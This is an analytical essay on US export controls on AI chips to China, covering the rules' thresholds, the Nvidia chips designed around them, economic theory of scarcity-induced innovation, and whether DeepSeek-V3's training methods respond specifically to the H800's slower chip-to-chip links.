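# US chip export controls and the efficiency of Chinese AI

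## What the controls restrict and what efficiency means

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia, and AI companies use thousands of them to build and run large language models. The Commerce Department tightened the restrictions in October 2023 and again in December 2024. The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), cites China's use of advanced computing for military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance as the reasons for the restrictions.

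Over the same years, Chinese companies have released models that perform better than their computing power, or compute, would suggest. A popular explanation is that engineers with too few chips learned to get more out of each one. Some commentators go further and conclude that the controls have backfired. Judging the explanation requires knowing what the controls restricted, when they did so, and what people mean by "efficient".

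### Three limits on a chip

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training and running it both consist mostly of multiplying these parameters by other numbers that represent text. In training, the chips process long stretches of text at once, compare the model's prediction of each next token (a word or part of a word) with the real one, and adjust the parameters. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. The chips first process the whole request at once, then generate the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before.

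How fast this goes depends on three properties of the hardware. Arithmetic speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second, usually given in trillions (TFLOPS). Memory bandwidth is how fast parameters move from the chip's memory to its arithmetic units. Chip-to-chip bandwidth is how fast chips exchange data.

When a chip generates text, memory bandwidth can limit its speed far more than arithmetic does. A model with 30 billion parameters of 2 bytes each takes up 60 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of Nvidia's H100. To generate one token for one user, the chip has to read all 60 gigabytes and do about two operations per parameter. The reading takes 18 milliseconds at the H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds at its peak speed of 989 TFLOPS, so the arithmetic units sit idle almost all the time. Serving many users at once helps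 because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them, though it must also read each user's KV cache, the stored record of earlier tokens. In training, thousands of tokens share each reading, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit.

Chip-to-chip bandwidth matters because the largest models do not fit on one chip, and no single chip could finish training one in a reasonable time. Each chip does part of the work and passes partial results to the others, often several times per layer. If the links are slow, the chips sit idle unless programmers can overlap the exchange with other computation. A manufacturer can reduce one of the three properties without changing the other two, and Nvidia has done this twice for the Chinese market.

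### The rules and the chips that Nvidia built around them

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that met both of two conditions. A chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions. It also had to score at least 4,800 when its speed in trillions of operations per second was multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Exporters needed a licence for any chip that met both conditions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, narrowly met both conditions. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and it does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992.

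According to Fortune (2023), the test included link speed because chips with fast links are best suited to networking together in data centres and supercomputers. But the rule covered only chips that met both the link-speed and processing-power thresholds, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the links alone. By November 2022 it was offering the A800, which had a chip-to-chip rate of 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100 (Euronews, 2022). A spokesperson said that nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit, which mattered legally because the rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate. Nvidia followed it with the H800, a version of the newer and much faster H100 with its links slowed in the same way.

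Both chips kept the full computing performance counted under the rule. Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Wafer Wars*, an analysis for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, that such chips had nearly identical performance in actual AI applications and that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China. Tech Wire Asia's *Nvidia has three more AI chips for China, circumventing US bans again* reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent spent $1 billion on around 100,000 A800s in August 2023. For about a year, then, Chinese buyers could legally get chips that lacked little besides fast links to other chips.

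The Bureau of Industry and Security closed that route in October 2023. It had learned, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that chips outside the first rule could train AI models nearly as well as the chips it covered. The two main changes, according to a bureau summary, were removing link speed from the test and adding a measure called performance density. The arithmetic score remained and was named total processing performance. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have combined many small chips, each under the limit, to match the power of a restricted one.

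The new rule had two tiers:

- The stricter tier covers any chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, and any chip with 1,600 or more whose density is at least 5.92.
- The lower tier covers data-centre chips with a performance from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and those with a performance of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Exporters could sell these to China after notifying the bureau, which had 25 days to object.

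The A800 and H800 immediately fell into the stricter tier. Nvidia's small L4 did too, which surprised Patel and colleagues because its total performance is low and it qualified only on performance density.

The US government meant the change as a warning to chip designers. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) summed up the message as "don't even bother", since the rules would catch up with any chip they built for China. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said of a chip redesigned around a particular limit that "I'm going to control it the very next day" (quoted in *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies). In October 2023 the SemiAnalysis writers also thought that Nvidia had no way left to game the rules, but they changed their minds within three weeks. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) described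 a new chip, the H20, that sat almost exactly on the limits for both performance and density.

Chiao (2023) calculates in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* that a total processing performance of 2,400 corresponds to 150 TFLOPS at 16 bits. The H20 reaches 148 TFLOPS, which gives it a score of 2,368. On a chip the size of the H100, that is a performance density of 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the lower tier would have applied. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 without even a notification.

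| Chip | Arithmetic at 16 bits (TFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 |
| A800 (for China) | 312 | 2.0 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 900 | 15,824 | 19.4 |
| H800 (for China) | 989 | 3.35 | 400 | 15,824 | 19.4 |
| H20 (for China) | 148 | 4.0 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 |

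The figures are for the versions that plug into Nvidia's own server boards, with 80 gigabytes of memory for the A100 and A800. The A100 and H100 figures come from Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications*, and the densities use the chip areas in HMC Tech's *NVIDIA A800 vs NVIDIA H100*. CSIS gives the speed of the H800's links as 300 gigabytes per second, but 400 is more commonly used. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* gave the H20's link speed as 900 gigabytes per second before the chip launched.

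The H800 and the H20 are restricted in nearly opposite ways. The H800 computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips less than half as fast. The H20 has the H100's full link speed and more memory bandwidth, but less than a sixth of its computing speed, so it is poor for training but good for generating text. In the example above, the H20 would read the 60 gigabytes in 15 milliseconds, compared with 18 for the H100. This is consistent with the estimate by Patel and colleagues that the H20 was over 20% faster than the H100 at language-model inference. The 2023 rule set no limit on memory bandwidth, so a chip could comply with it and still generate text faster than the banned H100.

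In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in almost every advanced AI chip. The rule covers stacks with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included every such stack then in production. The bureau reasoned that a fast processor with slow memory cannot use its speed, in training or in inference. It exempted memory already packaged with a processor, so the rule applied to loose stacks and did not affect the H20. The rule targeted Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, whose AI chips depended on imported memory. These chipmakers had expected the restriction, and according to Patel and colleagues, China had stockpiled millions of stacks from the Korean makers SK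 Hynix and Samsung in 2023.

The rules also have limits that affect how short of compute any Chinese company really was. They restrict the export of chips, but a company can also rent chips in another country over a network, known as remote access. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement to chips bound for Chinese-headquartered firms abroad, but it only asked for comments on foreign cloud providers with Chinese customers. Licensing has since both tightened and loosened. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that the H20 was made subject to a licence requirement and then approved for sale in August 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes a licensing path for the stronger H200 that opened in January 2026.

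### The companies

Seven Chinese developers recur in the evidence. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, is most often cited as proof that scarcity leads to efficiency. Most of the chips used for its V3 and R1 models were H800s and H20s that Nvidia had sold legally, according to *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, a spin-off from Tsinghua University) makes the GLM models, and MiniMax makes text and video models. Models are the main business of these four companies.

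Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can afford far more chips than a start-up can. Alibaba develops the Qwen models and runs a large cloud business, Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat, and ByteDance owns TikTok and the chatbot Doubao. All three also need many chips for inference because they serve very large numbers of users. Even without export controls, a start-up may be short of chips because it lacks money, whereas a shortage at ByteDance is more likely to result from the controls.

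### Four meanings of efficiency

When a newspaper calls a Chinese model efficient it may mean any of four things.

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a laboratory gets per unit of compute through better methods or data, on unchanged hardware. If a new method reaches last year's test scores with half the training compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Effective compute, the usual measure of a laboratory's resources, is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by physical compute. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, complicates this measure because it counts as algorithmic efficiency even though the gain depends partly on compute used by the stronger model's maker.

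Hardware utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. A team that raises it from 30% to 40% gets a third more training out of the same chips, though the model still needs the same number of operations.

More efficient inference uses less chip time for each token the finished model generates. A smaller KV cache, for example, lets one chip serve more users at once. These improvements do little to reduce chip time in the main training run, but they help with some newer training methods in which the model generates large amounts of text and learns from the results.

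Price is what the customer pays. It is only loosely related to cost, since a company can halve its price to win users and accept the loss. Price per token can also mislead when one model generates three times as many tokens as another to reach the same answer.

These quantities can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a laboratory needs 10^24 operations to train a conventional model and runs its H100s at 40% of peak, using about 700,000 chip-hours. It then switches to a mixture of experts, a design in which only a few of many sub-networks are active for each token. The new model reaches the same capability with 4 × 10^23 operations. But its tokens now travel between sub-networks on different chips, so the chips spend more time idle and utilisation drops to 25%. Training takes about 450,000 chip-hours. Algorithmic efficiency has risen by a factor of 2.5 and hardware utilisation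 has fallen by more than a third, so either figure alone would mislead a reader about how much the laboratory saved. On H800s, which have slower links, utilisation could fall further, and engineers would gain more by improving it.

### Four claims and what each would take to show

The popular explanation runs together four claims that can be true or false separately:

1. The controls redirected research in China toward methods that need less compute.
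2. They made efficiency improve faster than it otherwise would have.
3. The gains made up for the missing chips.
4. The controls are therefore a mistake.

Each compares what happened with what the same laboratories would have done with free access to chips, which nobody can observe. Most loose talk on the subject leaves out this counterfactual. A DeepSeek paper that describes a way to save memory does not show that research changed direction, because memory costs money everywhere and American laboratories look for such savings too. Showing a change would take evidence that DeepSeek worked on the problem more, sooner, or in a different way than it would have with plenty of H100s.

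Research can also change direction without speeding up. In October 2023, Patel and colleagues speculated that China might explore a different range of AI techniques from the rest of the world, on unconventional hardware such as analog chips. They added that none of these hardware approaches yet showed promise for the leading kinds of model. If China had done this, the first claim would have been true, but the second could well have been false.

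Chip controls can speed up efficiency gains without those gains making up for the lost chips, as another invented example shows. Suppose the controls leave a laboratory with a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have bought. Over three years its methods improve eightfold, whereas with plentiful chips they would have improved sixfold. The controls then account for a factor of 8/6, or about 1.3, and the laboratory ends up with one third of the effective compute it would have had. Anyone who credits the whole eightfold gain to the controls will wrongly conclude that they increased the laboratory's effective compute.

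Assessing the last claim also requires comparing the policy's results with its aims and alternatives, because a policy can be a mistake only in relation to them. The 2022 rule had military and surveillance aims, and public benchmark scores measure progress toward those only indirectly. The controls might fail to slow the development of Chinese models but still limit how many copies China can run. They might also slow development but still be a mistake if they cost American companies too many sales or do too much to encourage Chinese chipmakers.

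The counterfactual also depends on the date. A laboratory that trained on H800s bought in mid-2023 had chips as fast at arithmetic as the best American ones, but with slower links between them, so the comparison is with the same laboratory using H100s. A laboratory that could buy only H20s in 2024 lacked arithmetic speed, and a Huawei customer in 2025 may have faced a shortage of memory. If scarcity influences what researchers work on, it should have led them to different problems in each case.

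## How a shortage of chips could redirect research

Economists use the term induced innovation for the idea that scarcity of an input directs research toward saving it. The British economist John Hicks gave the classic statement in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), where he wanted to explain why inventions saved labour much more often than capital. He argued that capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, which made labour relatively expensive, and that a change in relative prices is itself "a spur to invention" aimed at the more expensive input. He called inventions that respond to such a change induced and all others autonomous, and he saw no reason for autonomous inventions to favour one input over another.

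The popular explanation of Chinese efficiency is that a shortage of chips encourages research into saving chips, just as a shortage of labour encourages research into saving labour. But an inventor also cares how much use an invention will get. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) models two opposing forces. The price effect encourages research on the scarce input, because whatever that input produces becomes more valuable, while the market size effect encourages research on the abundant input, because there is more of it to improve. For example, a method that saves a tenth of the computing work frees 10,000 chips at a company with 100,000, but only 1,000 at a company with 10,000.

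The elasticity of substitution determines which force is stronger. It measures how easily firms can replace one input with another, as the percentage by which they change the ratio of the two when their relative price changes by 1%.

### A laboratory with two inputs

Suppose that a laboratory's output depends on two things. One is effective compute, A × K, where K is the number of chips and A is chip-saving technique, which here covers both algorithmic efficiency and hardware utilisation. The other input, N, covers researchers, engineers and data, along with techniques for using them well. A standard way to combine the two, with a constant elasticity of substitution σ, is

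Output = [(A × K)^((σ−1)/σ) + N^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, so that people and data are poor substitutes for chips, this simplifies to

Output = 1 / (1/(A × K) + 1/N)

If both inputs equal 1, output is 0.5. Improving both by 1% raises output by 1%, and each side contributes half of the gain. If chips are cut to a quarter, output falls to 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2, and the chip side contributes four fifths of the gain from improving both by 1%. A researcher who could improve either side by 1% would then add four times as much output by working on the chip side as by working on the other.

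The table also includes a laboratory with plentiful chips. "Payoff" is output multiplied by the share of the gain, so a payoff of 0.25 means a 1% improvement adds about 0.0025 to output.

| Effective compute (N = 1, σ = 0.5) | Output | Chip side's share of a gain | Payoff to chip-saving research | Payoff to other research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
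| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

This redirection happens only if σ is below 1. If σ is 2, the same cut from 1 to 0.25 lowers the chip side's share from a half to a third, and the laboratory benefits more from putting effort into its people and data. If σ is exactly 1, the share stays at a half.

The laboratory is worse off even when its research turns toward saving chips. Its output has fallen by 60%, and A would have to quadruple to restore it. The payoff to chip-saving research has also fallen, from 0.25 to 0.16, because a better method would be applied to fewer chips, but the payoff to other research has fallen further. A laboratory with a fixed number of researchers would therefore move some of them to chip-saving work and might well make faster progress there. A laboratory that sets its research budget by the expected payoff would cut both kinds of research.

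Acemoglu later studied when scarcity speeds up progress as well as redirecting it. Economic historians had long debated H. J. Habakkuk's claim that scarce labour made American industry more inventive than British industry in the nineteenth century, while most standard growth models predict the opposite. Acemoglu (2009), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, showed that scarce labour encourages technical advance if better technology makes an extra worker less valuable, and discourages it if better technology makes an extra worker more valuable.

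In the two-input formula, better technique makes an extra chip less valuable only when the chip side's share of gains is below 1 − σ, which here is 0.5. This is why the benefit of chip-saving research rises when effective compute falls from 4 to 1, then drops when it falls to 0.25. On these assumptions, a moderate shortage at a laboratory that used to have plenty of chips encourages chip-saving research more than a severe shortage at one that never had many. A low σ is enough to redirect research, but progress speeds up only if chips were also fairly plentiful at the start.

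The laboratory in the first row gains as much from a 1% improvement as the one in the last row, which has a sixteenth of its effective compute. The laboratory with more compute can use the savings to train a larger model. American laboratories therefore have good reason to look for the same methods, and when both sides adopt one, their relative position stays the same. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, points out that a tenfold compute gap between two companies is still tenfold after both make the same saving.

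### Whether people and data can replace chips

The value of σ in the example is an assumption. The closest thing to a measurement is in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which studies a narrower pair of inputs: researchers and the compute they use for research. It uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Read directly, these data give an elasticity of about 2.6, meaning that compute and people replace each other easily.

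But realistic experiments get bigger as the best models do. Whitfill and Wu therefore also counted the experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its main models. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages, and they estimated an elasticity of −0.1, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this estimate, extra researchers don't help without extra experiments.

The two estimates lead the theory to opposite predictions for China, and neither is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company. As they acknowledge, this essentially fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which could badly distort the second estimate. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the scale of training to the regression should not have changed the first estimate, but it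 changed it completely.

Better data could also substitute for chips. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compares the contributions of better model designs and better training text, from the Reddit-linked web pages behind GPT-2 in 2019 to the carefully filtered collections of 2025. The simplest reading of its result is that data engineering produced most of the progress, though the article calls that reading naive. If that reading is even partly right, a laboratory short of chips could shift effort into cleaning and selecting text. Its measured algorithmic efficiency would then improve without any new chip-saving algorithm.

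### Testing an idea takes chips

The laboratory in the example can improve A without using any chips, but real laboratories need chips because they test ideas by training models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of each developer's research and development (R&D) compute spending that went into the final training of models it released. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, over slightly different periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute and OpenAI spent $5 billion, so the pattern holds across very different budgets.

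A shortage can therefore make a chip-saving method both more valuable and harder to find. In the example, the fourfold advantage of chip-saving research disappears if the shortage also cuts the pace of discovery in that research to a quarter without slowing other research.

How much a chip shortage would affect research depends on how much compute a discovery takes. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 methods used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, and adds up the compute reported in the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible on hardware no faster than eight H100s. The original Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was developed on a single machine about a hundredth as fast. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic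 progress in rival states.

The requirements are growing, however. Among methods that needed more than negligible computation, the total operations rose about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical new method in 2028 will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. That is small compared with the roughly 100,000 A800s that four Chinese companies bought in August 2023, but it would be a large commitment for a start-up. A quarter of the methods needed almost no computation, though some of these needed many chips at once. ZeRO, for example, which spreads the data structures used to train a model across chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

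Barnett counted only what researchers published about ideas that worked. This leaves out failed attempts and many of the later, larger runs that persuaded companies to trust a method. The omission could be large, given how much of companies' compute budgets Denain and Wu found outside final training. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by the University of Chicago group behind a related study, gives compute a larger role, arguing that historically the biggest advances needed a lot of it to develop and validate. The Transformer fits that view poorly if "develop" means having the idea and making it work once, but much better if it includes finding out that the design keeps improving at a thousand times the size.

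### Gains that depend on scale

Some methods also help more when a developer has more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small Transformers and LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. But most later refinements gave about the same modest gain at every size the researchers tried.

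Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the training runs of 2023 and estimated that efficiency had risen 3,360-fold since the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from switching to Transformers and from better balancing model size against the amount of training text, two changes whose benefit grows with compute. They infer that large developers gain more from new algorithms than small ones. They also expect limits on compute, including regulatory ones, to hinder the discovery of new algorithms, since a small laboratory may discard a method that would have worked well at scale.

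This result would count against the idea that scarcity breeds efficiency, but the evidence is thin. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the result relies on extending a trend by five orders of magnitude. The result also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer trained on the same compute. Chinese and American laboratories have all adopted the Transformer already, so the difference between them now depends on whether the next methods bring larger gains at large scale. An experiment with LSTMs cannot settle that.

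*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), the Chicago study, tested newer methods on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two changes to attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones, did worse than the baseline in the small model and nearly matched it in the larger one. Sparse attention, which lets a token draw on only some of the earlier ones, rose from 0.52 to 0.96 of the baseline's efficiency. A set of three methods that Sanderson and colleagues expected to help at any scale raised efficiency 3.5-fold in the small model but only 1.8-fold in the larger one. The benefit of those methods therefore also depended on scale, but it was greater in the smaller model, which favours a small laboratory. Two model sizes, both tiny, are too few to show whether either trend continues in larger models.

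The studies also disagree about mixture of experts, the design DeepSeek used for V3. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant twofold gain. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 7 to 11-fold gain and classify it as dependent on large amounts of compute, because the design's many sub-networks need a lot of memory and fast links between chips. Both teams took their figures from other people's work. If Sanderson and colleagues are right, a severe enough chip shortage would have prevented DeepSeek from achieving its best-known saving.

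### Why the savings were still there to find

Renting 2,000 chips for a year costs about $35 million at $2 an hour per chip, a price within the range that Denain and Wu assume for an H800. A method that did the same work with half as many chips would save more than $17 million, with or without export controls. Anyone who credits the controls with such a method has to explain why the company had not already looked for it.

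Hicks distinguished induced inventions that are worth using only at the new prices from those that "would have paid even before prices changed", had anyone known of them. A workaround for the H800's slow links is probably of the first kind, since a laboratory with full-speed links has less need of it. A smaller KV cache is of the second kind. Hicks thought such neglected savings were most likely in industries that had long kept to old methods, and less likely where technical change was continuous, as it was in language modelling in 2022.

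There are better reasons why developers might not have made these savings. While chips were easy to buy, enlarging a model may have been a surer use of researchers' limited time than redesigning one. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories with little compute take more risks on new algorithms, whereas a company about to start a very large training run prefers a proven recipe because failure would cost it far more. A company may also underinvest in methods that its rivals can copy.

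All of these apply to any laboratory with few chips, including one that simply lacks the money to buy more. It is also possible that nobody had been neglecting these savings. Several of the Chinese developers were young companies and may have found them about when they would have anyway, which would make the inventions autonomous in Hicks's sense. Epoch AI notes that the modern Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which have never been short of compute by Chinese standards. That counts against scarcity as the main source of the largest advances, although these companies also had exceptional researchers and the money to keep them.

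### Observations that would separate the explanations

The competing accounts predict different things:

- If the controls redirected research, the problems Chinese engineers worked on should match the weak point of the chips they had, such as the H800's slow links. A general rise in papers on efficiency is much weaker evidence, because interest in the subject could have grown everywhere.
- If ordinary cost pressure is enough, start-ups with similar budgets outside China should have adopted similar methods at about the same time. Within China, a shift at ByteDance or Alibaba is more telling than one at a start-up.
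- If a method saves money only under the controls, laboratories with unrestricted chips should ignore it. If they adopt it quickly, it would have paid without a shortage, and the most the controls can have done is bring it forward.
- If the controls made efficiency improve faster, Chinese laboratories should have improved faster than comparable laboratories elsewhere, after allowing for whatever they copied or distilled.
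- If the shortage held back discovery, Chinese contributions should cluster among methods that are cheap to test, with the ideas that need large experiments arriving from abroad.
- If scarcity was the cause, new chip-saving research should slacken when chips become easier to get. The methods already in use would probably stay, since a laboratory has no reason to give up a saving once it has found one.

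## Training methods designed for restricted chips

DeepSeek-V3 is the best case for checking whether Chinese engineers worked on the weak point of their chips, because DeepSeek published two detailed accounts of it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) describes the model and the training run. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), published five months later, explains how the hardware influenced the design and attributes parts of it directly to the H800's slower links.

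DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s in servers of eight. Chips within a server exchange data over NVLink, which Nvidia slowed on the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule. Data travel between servers over a separate network, InfiniBand, for which DeepSeek used Nvidia's ordinary 400-gigabit network cards. A method that reduces NVLink traffic may therefore be a response to the controls, while one that reduces InfiniBand traffic addresses a limit that American laboratories also face.

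### Mixture of experts and the traffic it creates

In each layer of a conventional language model, every token passes through the same large block of parameters. In all but its first few layers, V3 replaces this block with 257 smaller ones called experts. One expert processes every token. The model scores the other 256 for each token, picks the eight with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and the cost of training depends mainly on the smaller number.

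When some experts receive far more tokens than others, the chips that hold the less-used experts have to wait. The usual remedy, a penalty for uneven loads in the training objective, can make the model worse. DeepSeek mostly relied on adding a small correction to each expert's score. The correction goes down after a training step in which the expert received too many tokens and up after one in which it received too few. It affects which experts the model uses but not how much weight their outputs get.

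DeepSeek spread the 256 experts over 64 chips in eight servers. A token's eight experts are usually on different chips, so in every layer that has experts, the chips have to send tokens out and collect the results. DeepSeek found that this exchange took about as long as the computation.

To reduce traffic between servers, DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to experts on at most four servers. For each server, the model adds the token's two highest expert scores. It keeps the four servers with the highest sums and picks eight experts from those. A chip then sends the token once over InfiniBand to each of the four servers, where the receiving chip forwards it over NVLink to the chips that hold the chosen experts. Without the limit, a token might need eight InfiniBand transfers.

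Zhao and colleagues present this limit as a response to the H800, on which NVLink is only about four times as fast as InfiniBand. But DeepSeek's figures suggest that the slowed NVLink was not the bottleneck. In practice, NVLink carried 160 gigabytes per second in each direction and InfiniBand 50. In the time InfiniBand takes to deliver a token to a server, NVLink can therefore pass it on to 3.2 experts there, and V3 needs only two per server on average. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* notes that the model could have used up to 13 experts per token at the same communication cost. With the H100's faster NVLink, the tokens would still have had to cross InfiniBand, so the exchange would have taken about as long and the limit would have been just as useful.

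Moving the data also takes up part of the chip. An H800 has 132 small processors that normally do the model's arithmetic. DeepSeek reserved 20 of them to send tokens, forward them from InfiniBand to NVLink and add up the returning results. Zhao and colleagues consider this a waste of computing power and ask chipmakers to build dedicated communication hardware. An H100 also has 132 of these processors and would need some of them for the same job.

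### Hiding communication behind computation

DeepSeek also arranged the work so that chips could compute while tokens were in transit. It divided the model's layers into 16 consecutive stages, each on different chips. Small pieces of each batch of training text move forward through the stages to make predictions, then backward to work out how to adjust the parameters. A stage sits idle at the start of a batch, before the first piece reaches it, and again at the end.

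DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, feeds pieces in from both ends of the line at once, so each stage can pair a piece moving forward with one moving backward. The work on each piece has four parts: attention, sending tokens to the experts, the experts' computation and collecting the results. While one piece's tokens are travelling, the chip computes on the other piece. Since communication and computation took about the same amount of time, overlapping them could nearly halve the total.

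DualPipe also reduces idle time, though most of that improvement came from earlier work. Suppose a forward pass takes 1 unit of time, a backward pass takes 2 (half of it for parameter adjustments), and a paired forward and backward pass takes 3. By DeepSeek's formulas, each of 16 stages is idle for 45 units under a standard schedule from 2018, 15 under a 2023 method called ZeroBubble, and 14 under DualPipe. Zhao and colleagues report measurements for V3 in which a training step took 19.9 seconds, of which about 14 went to paired passes and 2 to idle time.

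The decision that best fits the H800's weakness was to train without tensor parallelism, a common method that splits each layer's calculations across the chips in a server. The chips then have to exchange partial results over NVLink several times per layer, and each exchange takes more than twice as long on an H800 as on an H100. Zhao and colleagues say they avoided the method because the limited NVLink bandwidth made it inefficient.

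Without tensor parallelism, each chip must hold more of the model and can run out of memory. DeepSeek therefore recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them and kept a running average of the parameters in the servers' ordinary memory. The H800's slow links thus led DeepSeek to save memory, even though the chip has as much memory as the H100.

### Eight-bit arithmetic

Developers usually train large models with 16-bit numbers, but V3 does most of its large multiplications with 8-bit numbers. These take up half the memory, and the H800 can in theory process them twice as fast. V3 also sends tokens to the experts in 8 bits, which halves the outgoing traffic.

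Eight bits can represent at most 256 different values, so engineers scale each group of numbers to fit the range those values cover. One very large number in a group can then cause most of the others to lose precision. DeepSeek limited this loss by using small groups, with 128 numbers each for intermediate results and blocks of 128 by 128 for parameters.

A second problem was that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products of 8-bit numbers. In one test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek solved it by moving the running total to more precise registers after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss in a 16-bit run.

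Only the smaller messages make up for slow links. The H800 has the same arithmetic units as the H100, and Zhao and colleagues describe the precision problem as affecting Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, which includes both chips. Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, although no open-weight model of this size had used it. Nvidia had also announced that its next generation of chips, Blackwell, would scale numbers in small groups, so it evidently expected customers with unrestricted access to chips to want the same technique.

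### Which methods answer the H800's defect

A reasonable test is whether a method would be worth its engineering cost on an unrestricted H100 with the same network between servers. This test follows Hicks's distinction between inventions that are profitable only at the new prices and neglected ones that would have been profitable at the old prices. The answers in the table are judgements based on how each method works, because DeepSeek hasn't published its engineering costs.

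| Method | What it saves | Worth it on an H100? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without tensor parallelism | Traffic inside a server | Doubtful | Answers the H800's defect |
| Limit of four servers per token | Traffic between servers | Yes | Useful on any chip |
| DualPipe | Time spent waiting for data | Yes | Useful on any chip |
| Processors reserved for communication | Time spent waiting for data | Yes | Useful on any chip |
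| 8-bit training with small scaling groups | Arithmetic, memory and traffic | Yes | Useful on any chip |
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | Yes | Predates the controls |
| ZeRO | Memory | Yes | Predates the controls |
| Multi-token prediction | Training text and generation time | Yes | Came from elsewhere |

Some of the methods, including DualPipe and the 8-bit method, build on earlier work outside China, though DeepSeek tuned many of its settings to the H800's exact link speeds. Google researchers published the basic mixture-of-experts design in 2017, and DeepSeek adapted it to use many small experts. Multi-token prediction, which trains the model to predict an additional token beyond the next one, follows a 2024 paper from Meta.

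On this test, little of V3's design responds specifically to the H800's reduced chip-to-chip bandwidth. The clearest case is the decision to avoid tensor parallelism, but DeepSeek's engineers also call that method costly in general, so they might have avoided it on H100s too.

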